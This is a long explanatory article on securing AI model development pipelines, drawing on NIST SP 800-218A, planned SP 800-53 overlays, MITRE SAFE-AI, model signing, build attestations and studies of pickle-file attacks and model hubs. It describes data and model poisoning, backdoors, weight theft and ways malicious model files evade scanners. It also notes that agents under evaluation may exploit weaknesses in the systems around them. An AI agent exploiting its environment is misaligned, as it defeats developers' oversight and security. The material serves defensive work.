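# Security and reliability controls for organisations that build AI models

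## What a model development pipeline contains and who has set out controls for it

A model development pipeline consists of the people, data, code, tools and machines that an organisation uses to turn raw data into a released AI model. A model artefact is anything the pipeline produces or depends on that needs protection. Artefacts include datasets, training code, configuration files and the weights, which are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Someone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it. Accidents are also a risk, since a failed disk or a mistyped command can destroy weeks of work.

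Security specialists describe such losses by the property an artefact has lost. Confidentiality means only authorised people and programs can read the artefact. Integrity means nobody has changed it without permission and no fault has corrupted it. Availability means it is there when someone needs it. The importance of each property changes as a model moves through the pipeline.

### From raw data to release

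A company that trains a language model to answer questions and write code begins by collecting text. Programs called crawlers copy web pages, and the company adds licensed books, public code and perhaps its own customers' records. More people can alter the data at this step than at any later one, because anyone who can edit a public web page can write a small part of it. Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024) warn that training datasets may come from unknown and untrusted sources. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published their guide, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, as SP 800-218A.

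Public text needs little confidentiality, but its integrity matters a great deal because an attacker can plant pages for the crawler to find. This is a form of data poisoning, which means placing or altering training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. Confidentiality matters for customer records because a leak is harmful regardless of its effect on the model. Availability matters later, when engineers find a fault in the finished model. They may be unable to trace the cause if the company has discarded the raw data or a source has gone offline.

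Raw text contains duplicates, spam and broken formatting, so engineers write filters to clean it. The filter code is as much an artefact as the dataset. A one-line change can drop every document in some language or admit pages that the filter used to block, and the dataset is too large for anyone to spot the difference by reading it. The engineers can make such a change, and so can the maintainers of outside software libraries that the filters call. Contractors who label examples can also affect the cleaned dataset. Keeping the filter's rules secret has some value, since someone who knows them can write poisoned text that passes. Losing the cleaned dataset is mostly a nuisance if the raw data and the exact version of the filters survive.

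Pretraining comes next and usually takes most of the computing power. Large numbers of processors run the model through the cleaned text, predicting each next fragment of a word and adjusting the weights to make the predictions slightly better. At intervals the system saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model and training state that lets an interrupted run restart. If a machine fails 50 minutes after the last checkpoint, the company has to repeat 50 minutes of work. A company that has lost all its checkpoints has to start pretraining again.

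Researchers, system administrators and the software that schedules jobs can all reach these files. If the company rents its machines, some of the cloud provider's staff may have access too. A late checkpoint is worth nearly as much to a thief as the pretrained model, and a single run can leave many of them in storage. They are also easy to carry, since a model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive. Loss of integrity is harder to notice than theft or deletion, because a wrong setting or a faulty processor may leave a model that still works, but somewhat worse, or worse in ways that the usual tests miss.

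A freshly pretrained model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Fine-tuning corrects this with smaller sets of example answers and with human judgements about which of two answers is better. Developers often use those judgements to train a second model, called a reward model, which scores the main model's answers. They then train the main model to earn higher scores. Someone who tampers with the reward model can therefore change the main model's behaviour without altering its weights or training text, so SP 800-218A recommends storing reward models separately from both. The people with access now include the annotators who write and rank answers, often for an outside firm. A model may also reproduce parts of its training data, which can expose confidential information. SP 800-218A advises developers to track which models they trained on payment or health records, and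 to decide whether only people with access to those records should have access to the model.

Evaluation adds test questions, answer keys, scoring code and reports of weaknesses. If test questions leak, they may end up in the next training set and inflate the next model's scores. A leaked report of weaknesses shows people how to attack the model. Altered results are worse, because managers rely partly on them to decide whether to release the model. If the testing system is out of service, managers must either delay the release or go ahead without the tests. During evaluation, as in some kinds of training, the model itself can also affect the pipeline. Many current models act as agents, carrying out long tasks with software tools, and testing an agent means letting it run commands on the developer's machines.

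The company then stores the approved version in a model registry, a catalogue of each version's weights, configuration and history. Few people need write access to the registry, but automated release programs do, and an attacker can use a stolen password for one of those programs just as well as an employee's. Anyone who swaps a model file in the registry affects every product that loads the model from there. If the registry loses older versions, the company cannot go back to one when the new model turns out to be faulty.

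At release, the company either keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access, or publishes them for download. Published weights no longer need to be kept confidential, but their integrity becomes more important because strangers will run the file and need a way to check that it is the one the company released. Some model file formats can contain code that runs when a user opens the file, so someone who tampers with a model can use it to attack the computer that loads it.

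In practice, engineers repeat steps, and users' conversations may become training data for the next version. Booth and colleagues point out that developers can version and reproduce source code with ordinary software methods, but the final weights exist only after training and fine-tuning, and nobody can fully track everything that went into them. They ask organisations to write down which parts of the model their secure practices do not cover.

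### Producers and acquirers

The company in this example may never meet the people who use its model. SP 800-218A therefore separates three roles. An AI model producer develops its own model, an AI system producer builds software that uses a model, and an AI system acquirer obtains a product or service that contains such software. If a hospital buys a note-taking service, the hospital is the acquirer, the firm that wrote the service is the system producer, and the laboratory whose language model turns speech into notes is the model producer.

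One company can hold more than one role, as a laboratory does when it sells a chatbot built on its own model. The division of roles also determines which safeguards each party can apply. For example, the hospital cannot inspect the laboratory's training data, and the laboratory does not control who logs in at the hospital. Booth and colleagues suggest that the parties sign an agreement that assigns each practice to one of them and sets out how each will show it has done its part. Their guide covers data sourcing, design, training, fine-tuning, evaluation and building models into other software, but not the deployment or operation of AI systems.

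### Controls, baselines and overlays

A control is a specific technical or organisational safeguard that reduces a risk. NIST was using the term before it began working on AI. Its catalogue of controls for information systems, SP 800-53, includes "least privilege", which gives each person and program only the access their task requires.

No organisation needs the whole catalogue, so NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) sets out three security baselines, or starting sets of controls, for systems of low, moderate and high impact. To choose one, an organisation rates the harm that would follow from a loss of confidentiality, of integrity and of availability, and the highest of the three ratings sets the level for the whole system. For example, a developer that plans to publish its model's weights might rate confidentiality low, availability moderate and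 integrity high, because a tampered file would spread to everyone who downloads it. The system that stores the weights would then count as high-impact. The developer may relax controls that serve only confidentiality if a risk assessment supports the change and security-relevant information stays protected.

Federal agencies must apply a minimum set of SP 800-53 controls to their systems, while private companies may choose to use the baselines. The baselines rest on assumptions that may not fit an AI laboratory. They do not address insider threats or advanced persistent threats, which are skilled, well-funded attackers who pursue one target for a long time. NIST expects an organisation facing either threat to need further controls from the catalogue.

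An overlay, in NIST's sense, adapts a catalogue of controls to one technology, setting or use. It can add, change or remove controls, and it can fill in values that the catalogue leaves open, such as how often to carry out a check. Any group with a shared interest may write one.

### NIST's work on controls for AI developers

NIST wrote SP 800-218A in response to Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order directed NIST to extend its existing framework for secure software development to generative AI and to "dual-use foundation models", the order's term for large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. NIST held a workshop in January 2024 and published the guide that July. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, as the White House's *House Document 119-28*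 (2025) records. But NIST still lists the guide among the documents that its newer work on AI will draw on.

That newer work is a set of SP 800-53 overlays for AI, from a project called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). According to NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, feedback from an earlier workshop on AI and cybersecurity led NIST to plan guidelines focused on implementation. NIST (2025) released the concept paper on 14 August 2025 and proposed five use cases in it. Four are for organisations that use AI and cover generative AI, predictive AI, single agents and multi-agent systems. The fifth is for AI developers.

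In its short description of the developer use case, NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* proposes to map the controls in SP 800-53 to the artefacts and practices in SP 800-218A, and to those in a separate draft on managing the misuse of powerful models. It marks this plan "resources pending". According to the paper, developers could then build on security processes they already run.

NIST's timetable has slipped. After the concept paper, it aimed to issue a first public draft, for one use case, early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it instead circulated an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI, with a plan for the whole series. NIST would publish an overview as NISTIR 8605 and four overlay volumes as NISTIR 8605A to 8605D (NIST, 2026). Volume A covers predictive AI, B covers generative AI, C is titled "Security Controls for AI Developers", and D covers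 both kinds of agent system. NIST aimed to release drafts of the overview and volume A by the third quarter of the fiscal year (April to June 2026), and to finish every volume in 2027 if resources allowed.

The plan also assumes that an organisation has already implemented the moderate baseline, so the overlays would add to it without repeating it. NIST said it would revisit this assumption and asked reviewers for alternatives. The assumption matters to developers because the moderate baseline is one of those that do not cover insiders and persistent attackers.

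COSAiS became COSIS, Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems, on 20 October 2026. President Trump had ordered federal agencies on 29 September to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The project's five use cases stayed the same apart from the new wording. The order, whose text appears in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, does not require agencies to alter documents they have already issued, and SP 800-218A kept its title.

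NIST has not published a draft of NISTIR 8605C. At the start of December 2026, the only overlay text on the project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, was the January outline for predictive AI. For now, developers looking for NIST's recommendations have only SP 800-218A and the general catalogue.

### Four views of what protection should consist of

NIST is not alone in proposing controls for the pipeline, and the proposals rest on four views that partly overlap.

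- **Existing security controls, adapted, are enough.** Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025), in *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI*, expect the controls for AI systems to be largely similar to those for any software, and MITRE's *SAFEAI Full Report*, from a non-profit that does research for the US government, also recommends controls from SP 800-53.
- **Every component's origin must be verified.** People who hold this view want a record that others can check for each dataset, software library and model that enters the pipeline.
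- **Protection must match the strongest likely attacker.** RAND, a US research organisation, ranks the protection of weights on a scale from SL1 to SL5 by the strongest attacker that each level should withstand.
- **AI agents in the pipeline must be restrained like insiders.** In October 2026 NIST and two US security agencies published practices for training and evaluating agents which, as The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports, advise developers to expect that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses in the systems around them.

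## The view that existing security controls, adapted, are enough

Training an AI model takes servers, storage, networks, user accounts and a lot of ordinary code. Someone trying to steal the model's weights has to get past these first, just as someone trying to steal payroll records would. NIST argues that because the security of an AI system depends heavily on the IT infrastructure beneath it, methods that manage risk in other software should also manage much of the risk in AI.

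Pillitteri and Vassilev also argue that reusing existing controls is practical. Many organisations know the controls in SP 800-53 and may already use them, so their staff have experience in choosing controls and keeping records. Assessors can keep using SP 800-53A, a companion guide with procedures for checking each control. A catalogue written only for AI would repeat much of SP 800-53 and would need new procedures and newly trained assessors. Where AI raises a new problem, an overlay can adapt the existing control.

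NIST's staff accept that models differ from other software. Booth and colleagues point out that AI blurs the usual boundary between a system's code and its data, because attackers can manipulate training data, settings and users' questions to make the system do things its developers did not intend. The dispute is over how much developers need to add to ordinary security, and SP 800-218A gives a rough measure of this.

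### What SP 800-218A adds to ordinary software security

SP 800-218A extends NIST's Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), which has four groups of practices: preparing the organisation (PO), protecting software (PS), producing well-secured software (PW) and responding to vulnerabilities (RV). Each practice consists of numbered tasks, so PS.1.3 is the third task under the first practice for protecting software.

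The guide contains 48 tasks, and 42 of them come from version 1.1 of the SSDF, three with altered wording. Booth and colleagues added nothing specific to AI for ten of the 42, such as securing developers' own computers. The other six tasks are new. Three of these deal with training data before use (PW.3). The remaining three are to monitor how software behaves in development environments (PO.5.3), to protect training and test data from unauthorised access and changes (PS.1.2), and to protect weights and configuration settings in the same way (PS.1.3).

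These numbers fit NIST's view that AI security is mostly familiar work, but they are weak evidence for it. Executive Order 14110 required NIST to extend the SSDF, so the result was bound to resemble it. A count of tasks also doesn't measure how hard each one is. Protecting the weights is one of the 48 tasks, and for a large laboratory it could be the most expensive.

Booth and colleagues rate 21 tasks as high priority, meaning critically important for the security of AI development compared with other tasks. They rate 22 as medium, meaning the task directly supports that security, and five as low, meaning the task helps but generally matters no more than most others. Four of the six new tasks are high priority. They do not report a scoring method, and they offer the ratings as a starting point for organisations to set their own. Under each task they distinguish recommendations, which an organisation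 should carry out, from considerations, which it should think about carrying out.

Much of the advice on development environments (PO.5) would help to contain a break-in. Booth and colleagues suggest isolating environments, such as separate machines for writing code, training and testing, from each other as far as is feasible. This makes it harder for an intruder on a test server to reach the training cluster. They recommend least privilege for training pipelines and model registries, and continuous monitoring of training activity and of changes to models in the registry. They also want developers to look for passwords and keys left in readable text. Monitoring tools should raise an alert when activity involving a model passes a risk threshold. For instance, a laboratory could set an alert for an account that normally reads one checkpoint a day and suddenly reads forty in an hour.

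Programmers usually keep a full copy of the source code on their own computers, but Booth and colleagues recommend only indirect access to weights (PS.1.1). An engineer might send a test question to a service that holds the weights and receive the model's answer, but never the file. They also recommend that developers consider barring all human access to weights. The same task includes storing reward models separately, which works best when each store has its own administrators, so that one stolen password does not open both. For further protection in proportion to the risk, the guide lists options including encryption, approval by more than one person, and "air-gapped" machines, which have no connection to other networks (PS.1.3).

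Hashes and signatures let other people check whether a released model has been altered (PS.2), a task Booth and colleagues rate medium. A cryptographic hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so anyone who downloads the model can recompute the hash and compare it with the published one. An attacker who can replace the published hash defeats this check. A digital signature is harder to forge, because the developer makes it with a private key and anyone can verify it with the matching public key. Neither method shows that the file was sound when the developer signed it, and a model that learned something harmful from poisoned data will still carry a valid signature.

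Scanning and testing are meant to find faults inside the model. Developers should scan every model for malware, vulnerabilities and backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers (PW.7). They should also test it, for example by having staff attack it as an outsider would, and test it again after retraining or adding a new source of data (PW.8). With ordinary software, testers can often tell from the changed lines which functions to recheck. Retraining can change weights throughout the model, so testers have no comparable guide. Booth and colleagues also advise developers to allow for the time and expense of rebuilding a model when they plan their response to a vulnerability.

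Scanning models for malware is part of a high-priority task, while choosing a file format that limits or rules out hidden code is only a consideration under a low-priority one (PW.6.1). This ranking looks odd because a safe format removes much of the danger that scanning is meant to detect. A developer could reasonably give the choice of format a higher priority.

NIST is revising the SSDF. The draft, *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), proposes new and improved practices, tasks and examples for software in general. Comments closed on 30 January 2026, and in March NIST still listed version 1.1 and the AI guide, SP 800-218A, as the final texts. The AI guide takes its task numbers and most of its wording from version 1.1, so NIST would have to update it if a final version 1.2 changed either.

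### From a use case to an overlay

SP 800-218A is organised around software development tasks and does not provide SP 800-53 controls for assessors to check. The planned developer overlay would supply them. Pillitteri and Vassilev describe how to make an overlay, starting with a use case that states who uses the system, for what purpose and with what data. One use case could be a laboratory that pretrains a language model on rented machines.

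The organisation next assesses its risks. It lists the threats and the weaknesses each could exploit, then estimates how likely each threat is and how much harm it would cause. It concentrates on the risks that AI adds, because NIST assumes that a general security programme already covers the rest. For generative AI, the added risks include data poisoning, model poisoning and the extraction of training data.

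The organisation then picks controls for each risk. Pillitteri and Vassilev give a sample list for model poisoning, by which they mean deliberately corrupting a model to cause wrong behaviour, bias, hidden backdoors or worse performance. They call the list notional and leave it open-ended. They wrote it for organisations that use generative AI, but most of it also applies to developers. The controls in the table below are theirs, and the right-hand column is an illustration.

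| Control | What it could mean for a developer's weights |
|---|---|
| AC-06, Least Privilege | Only the training job can write checkpoints |
| CM-02, Baseline Configuration | The laboratory keeps an approved record of the run's code, libraries and settings |
| CM-03, Configuration Change Control | A second person approves any change to that record |
| SC-28, Protection of Information at Rest | The storage system encrypts checkpoints |
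| SC-32, System Partitioning | Training machines are separate from office systems |
| SI-03, Malicious Code Protection | A scanner checks model files before anyone opens them |
| SI-04, System Monitoring | An alert goes off when an unfamiliar account reads or changes the weights |
| SI-07, Software, Firmware and Information Integrity | The laboratory records a hash for each checkpoint |
| SI-07(01), Integrity Checks | The job recomputes the hash before restarting from a checkpoint |
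| SI-10, Information Input Validation | The pipeline rejects malformed training records |
| SR-03, Supply Chain Controls and Processes | Staff vet the suppliers of outside models and libraries |

Tailoring fits these controls to the use case. The organisation can limit a control to the parts of the system where it makes sense, set any values it leaves open, add instructions, or replace it with a compensating control, which gives similar protection by other means. For example, if encrypting temporary storage would slow training too much, the laboratory could keep that storage on an isolated network and wipe it after each run.

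The last step is gap analysis, in which the organisation compares the tailored list with its existing controls and looks for AI risks that those controls don't cover. Pillitteri and Vassilev note that a control may not apply to every component of a system. For example, a laboratory might monitor every office laptop but not its training cluster.

NIST's January 2026 outline for predictive AI tailors existing controls only lightly. NIST worked through eleven sample controls, five of them from the moderate baseline, and listed nearly 50 more candidates. It kept the wording of all eleven requirements and suggested a value for an open setting in only one. Everything else it added was explanatory text. This fits the view that the controls for AI are largely the same as those for other software, although NIST was still asking reviewers whether to add controls that SP 800-53 lacks.

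One entry in the outline shows why developers cannot use an overlay written for AI users unchanged. SC-07(10) is a control against exfiltration, the unauthorised transfer of data out of a system. NIST applies it during deployment and maintenance but not during training. It assumes that exfiltration may do less harm during development, when ordinary IT methods may be able to prevent it. That may be reasonable for a factory that trains a model to predict when its machines will break down, but a laboratory pretraining a language model accumulates valuable checkpoints during training, so the developer overlay will need a different assumption.

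### A worked example: least privilege for a training job

NIST has not published the developer overlay, so the entry below is an illustration, not NIST's text. It follows the template in the January outline and applies AC-06, Least Privilege, to a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. The program is a pretraining job that runs for several weeks on a rented cluster. In its own entry for AC-06, NIST suggests giving each training pipeline a unique identity and restricting service accounts to specific datasets, model artefacts and computing resources.

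| Template field | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Control | AC-06, Least Privilege |
| In the moderate baseline | Yes |
| Lifecycle phase | Model training |
| Assumptions | The laboratory manages human and machine accounts in one identity system, and its job scheduler can create a separate account for each run |
| Organisation-defined parameters | None |
| Changes to the control's wording | None |
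| Added discussion: permitted | Read one fixed version of the cleaned dataset and the approved code and settings; create new checkpoints; read checkpoints from the same run; write logs |
| Added discussion: forbidden | Change data or code; overwrite or delete checkpoints; read other models; write to the model registry; create accounts; connect to the internet |
| Added discussion: duration | Credentials work only on the run's own machines and expire after one hour unless the scheduler renews them; the scheduler disables the account when the run ends |
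| Related controls | AU-02, Event Logging; CM-05, Access Restrictions for Change; SC-28, Protection of Information at Rest |
| Further references | SP 800-218A, tasks PS.1.1 and PS.1.3 |
| Attack identifiers | NISTAML.011 and NISTAML.013, the codes in NIST's own AC-06 entry for attacks that the control addresses |

An engineer can work out which permissions a training job needs by following what it does. The job loads code, settings and data, saves a checkpoint at intervals, and reads the latest checkpoint to resume after a crash. It never needs to delete old checkpoints, so a separate clean-up account can do that, with permission to delete files more than two weeks old but not to read them. An intruder who takes over the training job then cannot destroy earlier checkpoints, and one who takes over the clean-up account cannot copy them.

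An assessor could test this entry by using the job's account on a spare machine in the cluster to try each forbidden action, checking that the system refuses it and logs the attempt. The assessor should also try the credentials after the run has ended, since leftover accounts are easy to overlook.

The example also shows the limits of least privilege. The job has to read and write its own weights, so the recommendation to allow only indirect access cannot apply to it, and an intruder who controls the job can also read the weights. The intruder could also save a corrupted checkpoint under the job's name. Blocking the internet connection makes theft harder, but that depends on network controls outside AC-06. Whoever administers the identity system can change all of these permissions, so the laboratory would need a matching entry for its administrators.

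### SAFE-AI and the Cyber AI Profile

Nine months before NIST's outline, a team at MITRE published a similar mapping, *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), for people who secure or assess systems that contain AI. *SAFE-AI* divides such a system into its environment (infrastructure and networks), its AI platform (the software), its models and its data. For each threat, it lists the relevant controls for each part and describes the risk that remains once those controls are in place.

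Their list has 100 controls from SP 800-53. They label 78 as part of the moderate baseline, seven as only in the high baseline and 15 as in neither. An organisation that already runs the moderate baseline would therefore have nearly four-fifths of the list, which supports NIST's expectation. But the 15 in neither baseline include signed components and provenance (the record of where an artefact came from and what was done to it), both of which matter a good deal to developers.

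MITRE and NIST differ on model poisoning. Nine of NIST's eleven sample controls appear among MITRE's 100, but MITRE lists only one, SR-03 on supply chains, against model poisoning. Its description of the threat also recommends restricting access, testing continually and recording normal performance. MITRE puts the controls for such measures under other threats, such as loss of models and backdoor insertion, so an assessor who looked up only the entry for model poisoning would miss them. Both teams drew on the same catalogue but judged differently where each control belongs. A developer would do well to compare the two lists before relying on either.

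Kressel and colleagues also qualify the claim that assessors already know how to check these controls. They argue that assessors whose criteria come from conventional IT may overlook threats specific to AI, partly because AI systems often do not behave the same way each time. Their remedy still fits NIST's approach because it keeps the usual assessment process and adds interview questions for each control. For AC-06, the assessor asks what permissions each group has for the models and whether any role has more access than it needs. They write that poisoning attacks may go undetected even with vigilant monitoring and testing, and that access controls can reduce but not eliminate the risk from insiders.

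*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is more general. This preliminary draft, IR 8596, applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which sets out security outcomes and leaves the choice of controls to each organisation. The profile covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. It is intended for any organisation that develops or uses AI, and its examples include restaurants that use AI to forecast demand and insurers that use it to set premiums.

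Only the profile's part on securing AI systems directly concerns the development pipeline, and it also covers supply chains, data and machine-learning infrastructure. Like the planned overlays, the profile is for organisations that already have a cybersecurity programme. Megas and colleagues accept that flaws in AI tend to be harder to predict, find and diagnose than flaws in other computer systems, and that some are inherent in the model or its training data. A security team could use the profile to agree on goals with managers, but would need the overlays for specific controls. NIST planned to follow the preliminary draft with a fuller public draft in 2026.

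### Whether the guidance is specific enough

A developer who reads all this guidance will learn a good deal about what to do, less about how to do it and very little about how well it works. NIST's staff concede some of these gaps. Booth and colleagues describe their recommendations as the "what" and say NIST may later add examples of the "how". Pillitteri and Vassilev observe that security guidelines for AI are often very high-level and that organisations need guidelines which assessors can check consistently.

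Some of the vagueness is deliberate. A university group that fine-tunes a small public model does not need the same measures as a laboratory that trains one of the largest, and detailed instructions would soon go out of date. Booth and colleagues tell readers not to treat their guide as a checklist, and expect them to weigh risk, cost and feasibility. They also refer developers to the general SSDF for examples of how to carry out each task. NIST's draft entry for AC-06 is specific enough for an engineer to start work from.

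In other places, the guidance leaves out details that a developer needs. RA-05, the control for vulnerability scanning, does not specify how often to scan. This is the only setting for which NIST suggested a value in its eleven samples. NIST suggests scanning at deployment, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals that the organisation defines. The organisation still has to choose the interval and decide which changes are significant. That decision is hard during pretraining, when the weights change continually. The example answers in SAFE-AI have similar gaps, with "[XYZ]" wherever an organisation must supply its own roles, permissions or limits.

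An organisation can therefore set its own standard and then pass an assessment against it. One laboratory might only encrypt its weights, while another might keep them on machines with no outside connection and require two people to approve every copy. Both could argue that they had followed the advice in SP 800-218A to protect weights in proportion to the risk, though the second laboratory's weights would be far harder to steal.

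There is even less evidence on how well the controls work. The priorities in SP 800-218A and the control lists from NIST and MITRE are based on expert judgement and catalogues of known attacks. They do not include figures for how often a control stops an attack or how much it delays one. A laboratory could collect some of these figures itself, for instance by giving a test team an ordinary engineer's login and timing how long the team takes to copy a checkpoint with and without a given control.

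Encryption works on a file of weights just as it does on payroll records, and decades of experience with passwords, permissions and backups apply to both. That experience helps much less when the danger lies in what a model has learned. Scanning models for backdoors is part of a high-priority task, but Booth and colleagues warn in their introduction that some models may be so complex that they are hard to inspect thoroughly. An assessor can confirm that a laboratory ran the scan, but a clean result does not prove that the model has no backdoor.

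## The view that every component's origin must be verified

Inspecting a model may not reveal what it has learned, but a developer can still ask who made it and from what. Supply-chain security groups want that answer to be verifiable for everything that enters the pipeline. A laboratory that fine-tunes a public model takes in the weights, datasets, the software libraries that process them, and every library those libraries depend on. These can total thousands of components, mostly made by people the laboratory has never dealt with. The laboratory usually chooses them by name, which is weak evidence of origin because whoever controls the account, the server or a mirror can put a different file under the same name.

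Models also pass through several parties before reaching users. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the largest public model hub, reports that individuals and small groups compress, adapt and redistribute other people's models, and now influence much of what typical users can run.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), proposes that producers make signed claims about their models. An integrity claim ties the producer's identity to the exact contents of the files. A provenance claim adds the process and inputs used to make them, and further claims can cover properties such as a test score. Whoever downloads the model decides which identities to trust before accepting any claims. If a claim proves false, they know whose other claims to doubt.

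### How signing a model works

The Open Source Security Foundation maintains a tool for signing models. In Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the tool's developers recommend using it with Sigstore, a signing service that doesn't require producers to keep a long-lived secret key. With Sigstore, signing takes six steps.

1. The tool computes a cryptographic hash, also called a digest, for each file in the model. To save time it can process several files, or several parts of a very large file, at once.
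2. It writes the file paths and digests into a list called a manifest.
3. The training workflow proves its identity to Sigstore's certificate authority with a token from a login service. The authority issues a certificate that ties this identity to a new signing key and soon expires.
4. The tool signs the manifest with that key. One signature covers the whole model, because the manifest lists every file's digest.
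5. The signature and certificate go into a transparency log, a public record that accepts new entries but lets nobody alter old ones. The workflow receives proof that the log contains its entry.
6. The producer publishes the signature, certificate and proof in a small separate file, so signing works with any model format.

A developer who downloads the model first checks that the signer is someone they accept for this model. They then verify the certificate, the log proof and the signature, recompute every file's digest and compare the results with the manifest. CoSAI advises doing this straight after the download and again just before loading the model. The second check would catch a change made on the developer's disk.

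The log lets a company look for signatures that it did not authorise. If a rogue insider releases a model as if the company had signed it, the log makes the release visible, but somebody at the company has to be watching. Sigstore's developers therefore overstate the protection when they write that it stops such a release. CoSAI recommends signing at the end of training as well as at publication, because a signature made only at publication would cover any changes an insider had made to the files since training ended.

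Signing only a model's weights leaves its other files unverified. Many models come with a template, which is text or code that wraps each user's message before the model processes it. *Conjunctive Poisoning* describes an attack through template files, which people often edit after the weights have been signed.

*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) explains that the attack fails if the producer signs the entire release and the user verifies all of it each time the model runs.

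### What a build attestation adds

An attestation is a signed statement about how an organisation made an artefact, or about the state of a machine. In ordinary software, a build turns source code into a runnable program. Google (2023) argued that a training run is a kind of build, so developers could document it in the same way.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an OpenSSF framework for such documents. Its build attestations record the builder's identity, the instructions and parameters, the environment variables and the digests of dependencies, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). For a fine-tuning run, the attestation would record the cluster that ran the job, the training code version, the settings, and digests of the base model and dataset. A company could then accept only models that its own cluster had trained from code in its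 own repository. This check would reject a model that an engineer had trained on a laptop, even if it was signed with a valid company login and passed the signature check.

SLSA grades builds by how hard it is to falsify the record. Version 1.0, from 2023, has three build levels:

- At level 1, the producer supplies a record of the build, which may be unsigned and easy to forge.
- At level 2, a hosted build service generates and signs the record.
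- At level 3, the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key out of reach of the build's own steps.

*Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) describes an older scale with a fourth level, which required review by two people and "hermetic" builds that use only inputs declared in advance. The version 1.0 build levels leave out both requirements. They also don't grade the inputs, so a level 3 build can produce an accurate record of training on poisoned data.

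Signing tools for models do not yet fully support this approach. In September 2025, CoSAI described signed provenance as a goal for future releases of OpenSSF's tool. Developers who want a full attestation for a training run may therefore have to build part of the system themselves.

### Model files that can run code

Provenance helps a developer decide whether to trust a file, but the file's format determines what can happen when someone opens it. The best-known risk comes from pickle, a Python format that many model publishers still use. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that a pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, which the loader follows in order, keeping intermediate results in a stack. One instruction fetches a function by name, and another calls it with values from the stack. Ordinary files use these instructions to rebuild a model's arrays of weights.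 A malicious file can use them to call the function that runs operating-system commands and send the developer's passwords to a stranger while the file is still loading, before anyone uses the model.

Formats such as safetensors and GGUF restrict the file to data in a fixed layout, so it contains no code for the loader to run. They do not make the weights themselves trustworthy. A model repository may also include separate Python code for loading an unusual model, and a safe weights format offers no protection against that code if a developer runs it.

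Developers who need pickle files can use a restricted loader, which blocks any function outside an approved list. Such loaders also reject some harmless models. Qin and colleagues report that one of these loaders, PickleBall, failed to load 51 of 252 harmless models in its own evaluation.

Scanners look for dangerous instructions without running the file. Qin and colleagues tested three scanners and found that none could scan seven malicious files whose packaging hid the pickle content from scanners but not from the software that loads models. ModelScan, one of the three, also missed both examples of a new attack in which the file changes a lookup table and then fetches a dangerous function by number instead of by name.

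False alarms were common. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, flagged 177 of the 697 harmless files it scanned, or 25%. Most of these files had no valid scan result on Hugging Face, so the rate for the whole hub may differ. Hugging Face had labelled 21 other files in the study "unsafe", but the researchers found nothing malicious in them. Engineers who keep seeing false alarms may start to ignore warnings.

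Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, traces how a file would use each suspicious function and asks a language model to judge whether that use is legitimate. Across three runs on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, it missed no attacks and flagged an average of 0.7% of the harmless files. This is a large improvement, but the team assembled the test files itself and included attacks it had designed the scanner to catch. Attackers who know how DITTO works might evade it, perhaps by adding text that misleads the language model.

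Among the hubs that *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) compared, only Hugging Face had active, documented scanning of uploads. PyTorch Hub ran Python code from repositories with no protection at the hub level.

### Measurements of public model hubs

Researchers have measured several of these risks on Hugging Face. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) counted signed commits, which tie a change in a repository to someone's key. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) looked for custom loading code. Liu and Tsai's *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) examined quantised models, which store each weight with fewer bits to run on smaller computers. It checked whether publishers recorded the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings used to produce each file, which an outsider may need to reproduce it.

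| Source | Sample | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* | 63,182 repositories | Published 2023 | 132 (0.21%) had signed commits |
| *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* | 2,107,935 models | Published January 2026 | 36,697 (1.74%) included custom code |
| Qin and colleagues | 10,023 repositories with over 1,000 monthly downloads | Created July 2025 to June 2026 | 929 (9.3%) contained pickle-based models |
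| Liu and Tsai | 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of quantised GGUF models | August 2026 | None fully recorded the build environment |

The signing figure is the least useful guide to current practice because it predates OpenSSF's tool and measures a different kind of signature. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) also reports that Hugging Face did not expose its users' public keys, so the researchers had to rely on the site's own verification display. Signing has since become much more common among some publishers. According to CoSAI, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025.

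Signatures also give no protection unless someone checks them, and AI agents that install software rarely do. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026) reports 1,920 trials with six research software projects. The assistants opened provenance information in only nine trials and never ran a verification command. A developer that lets agents install packages would be safer with an installer that refuses unverified components.

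### Bills of materials for AI

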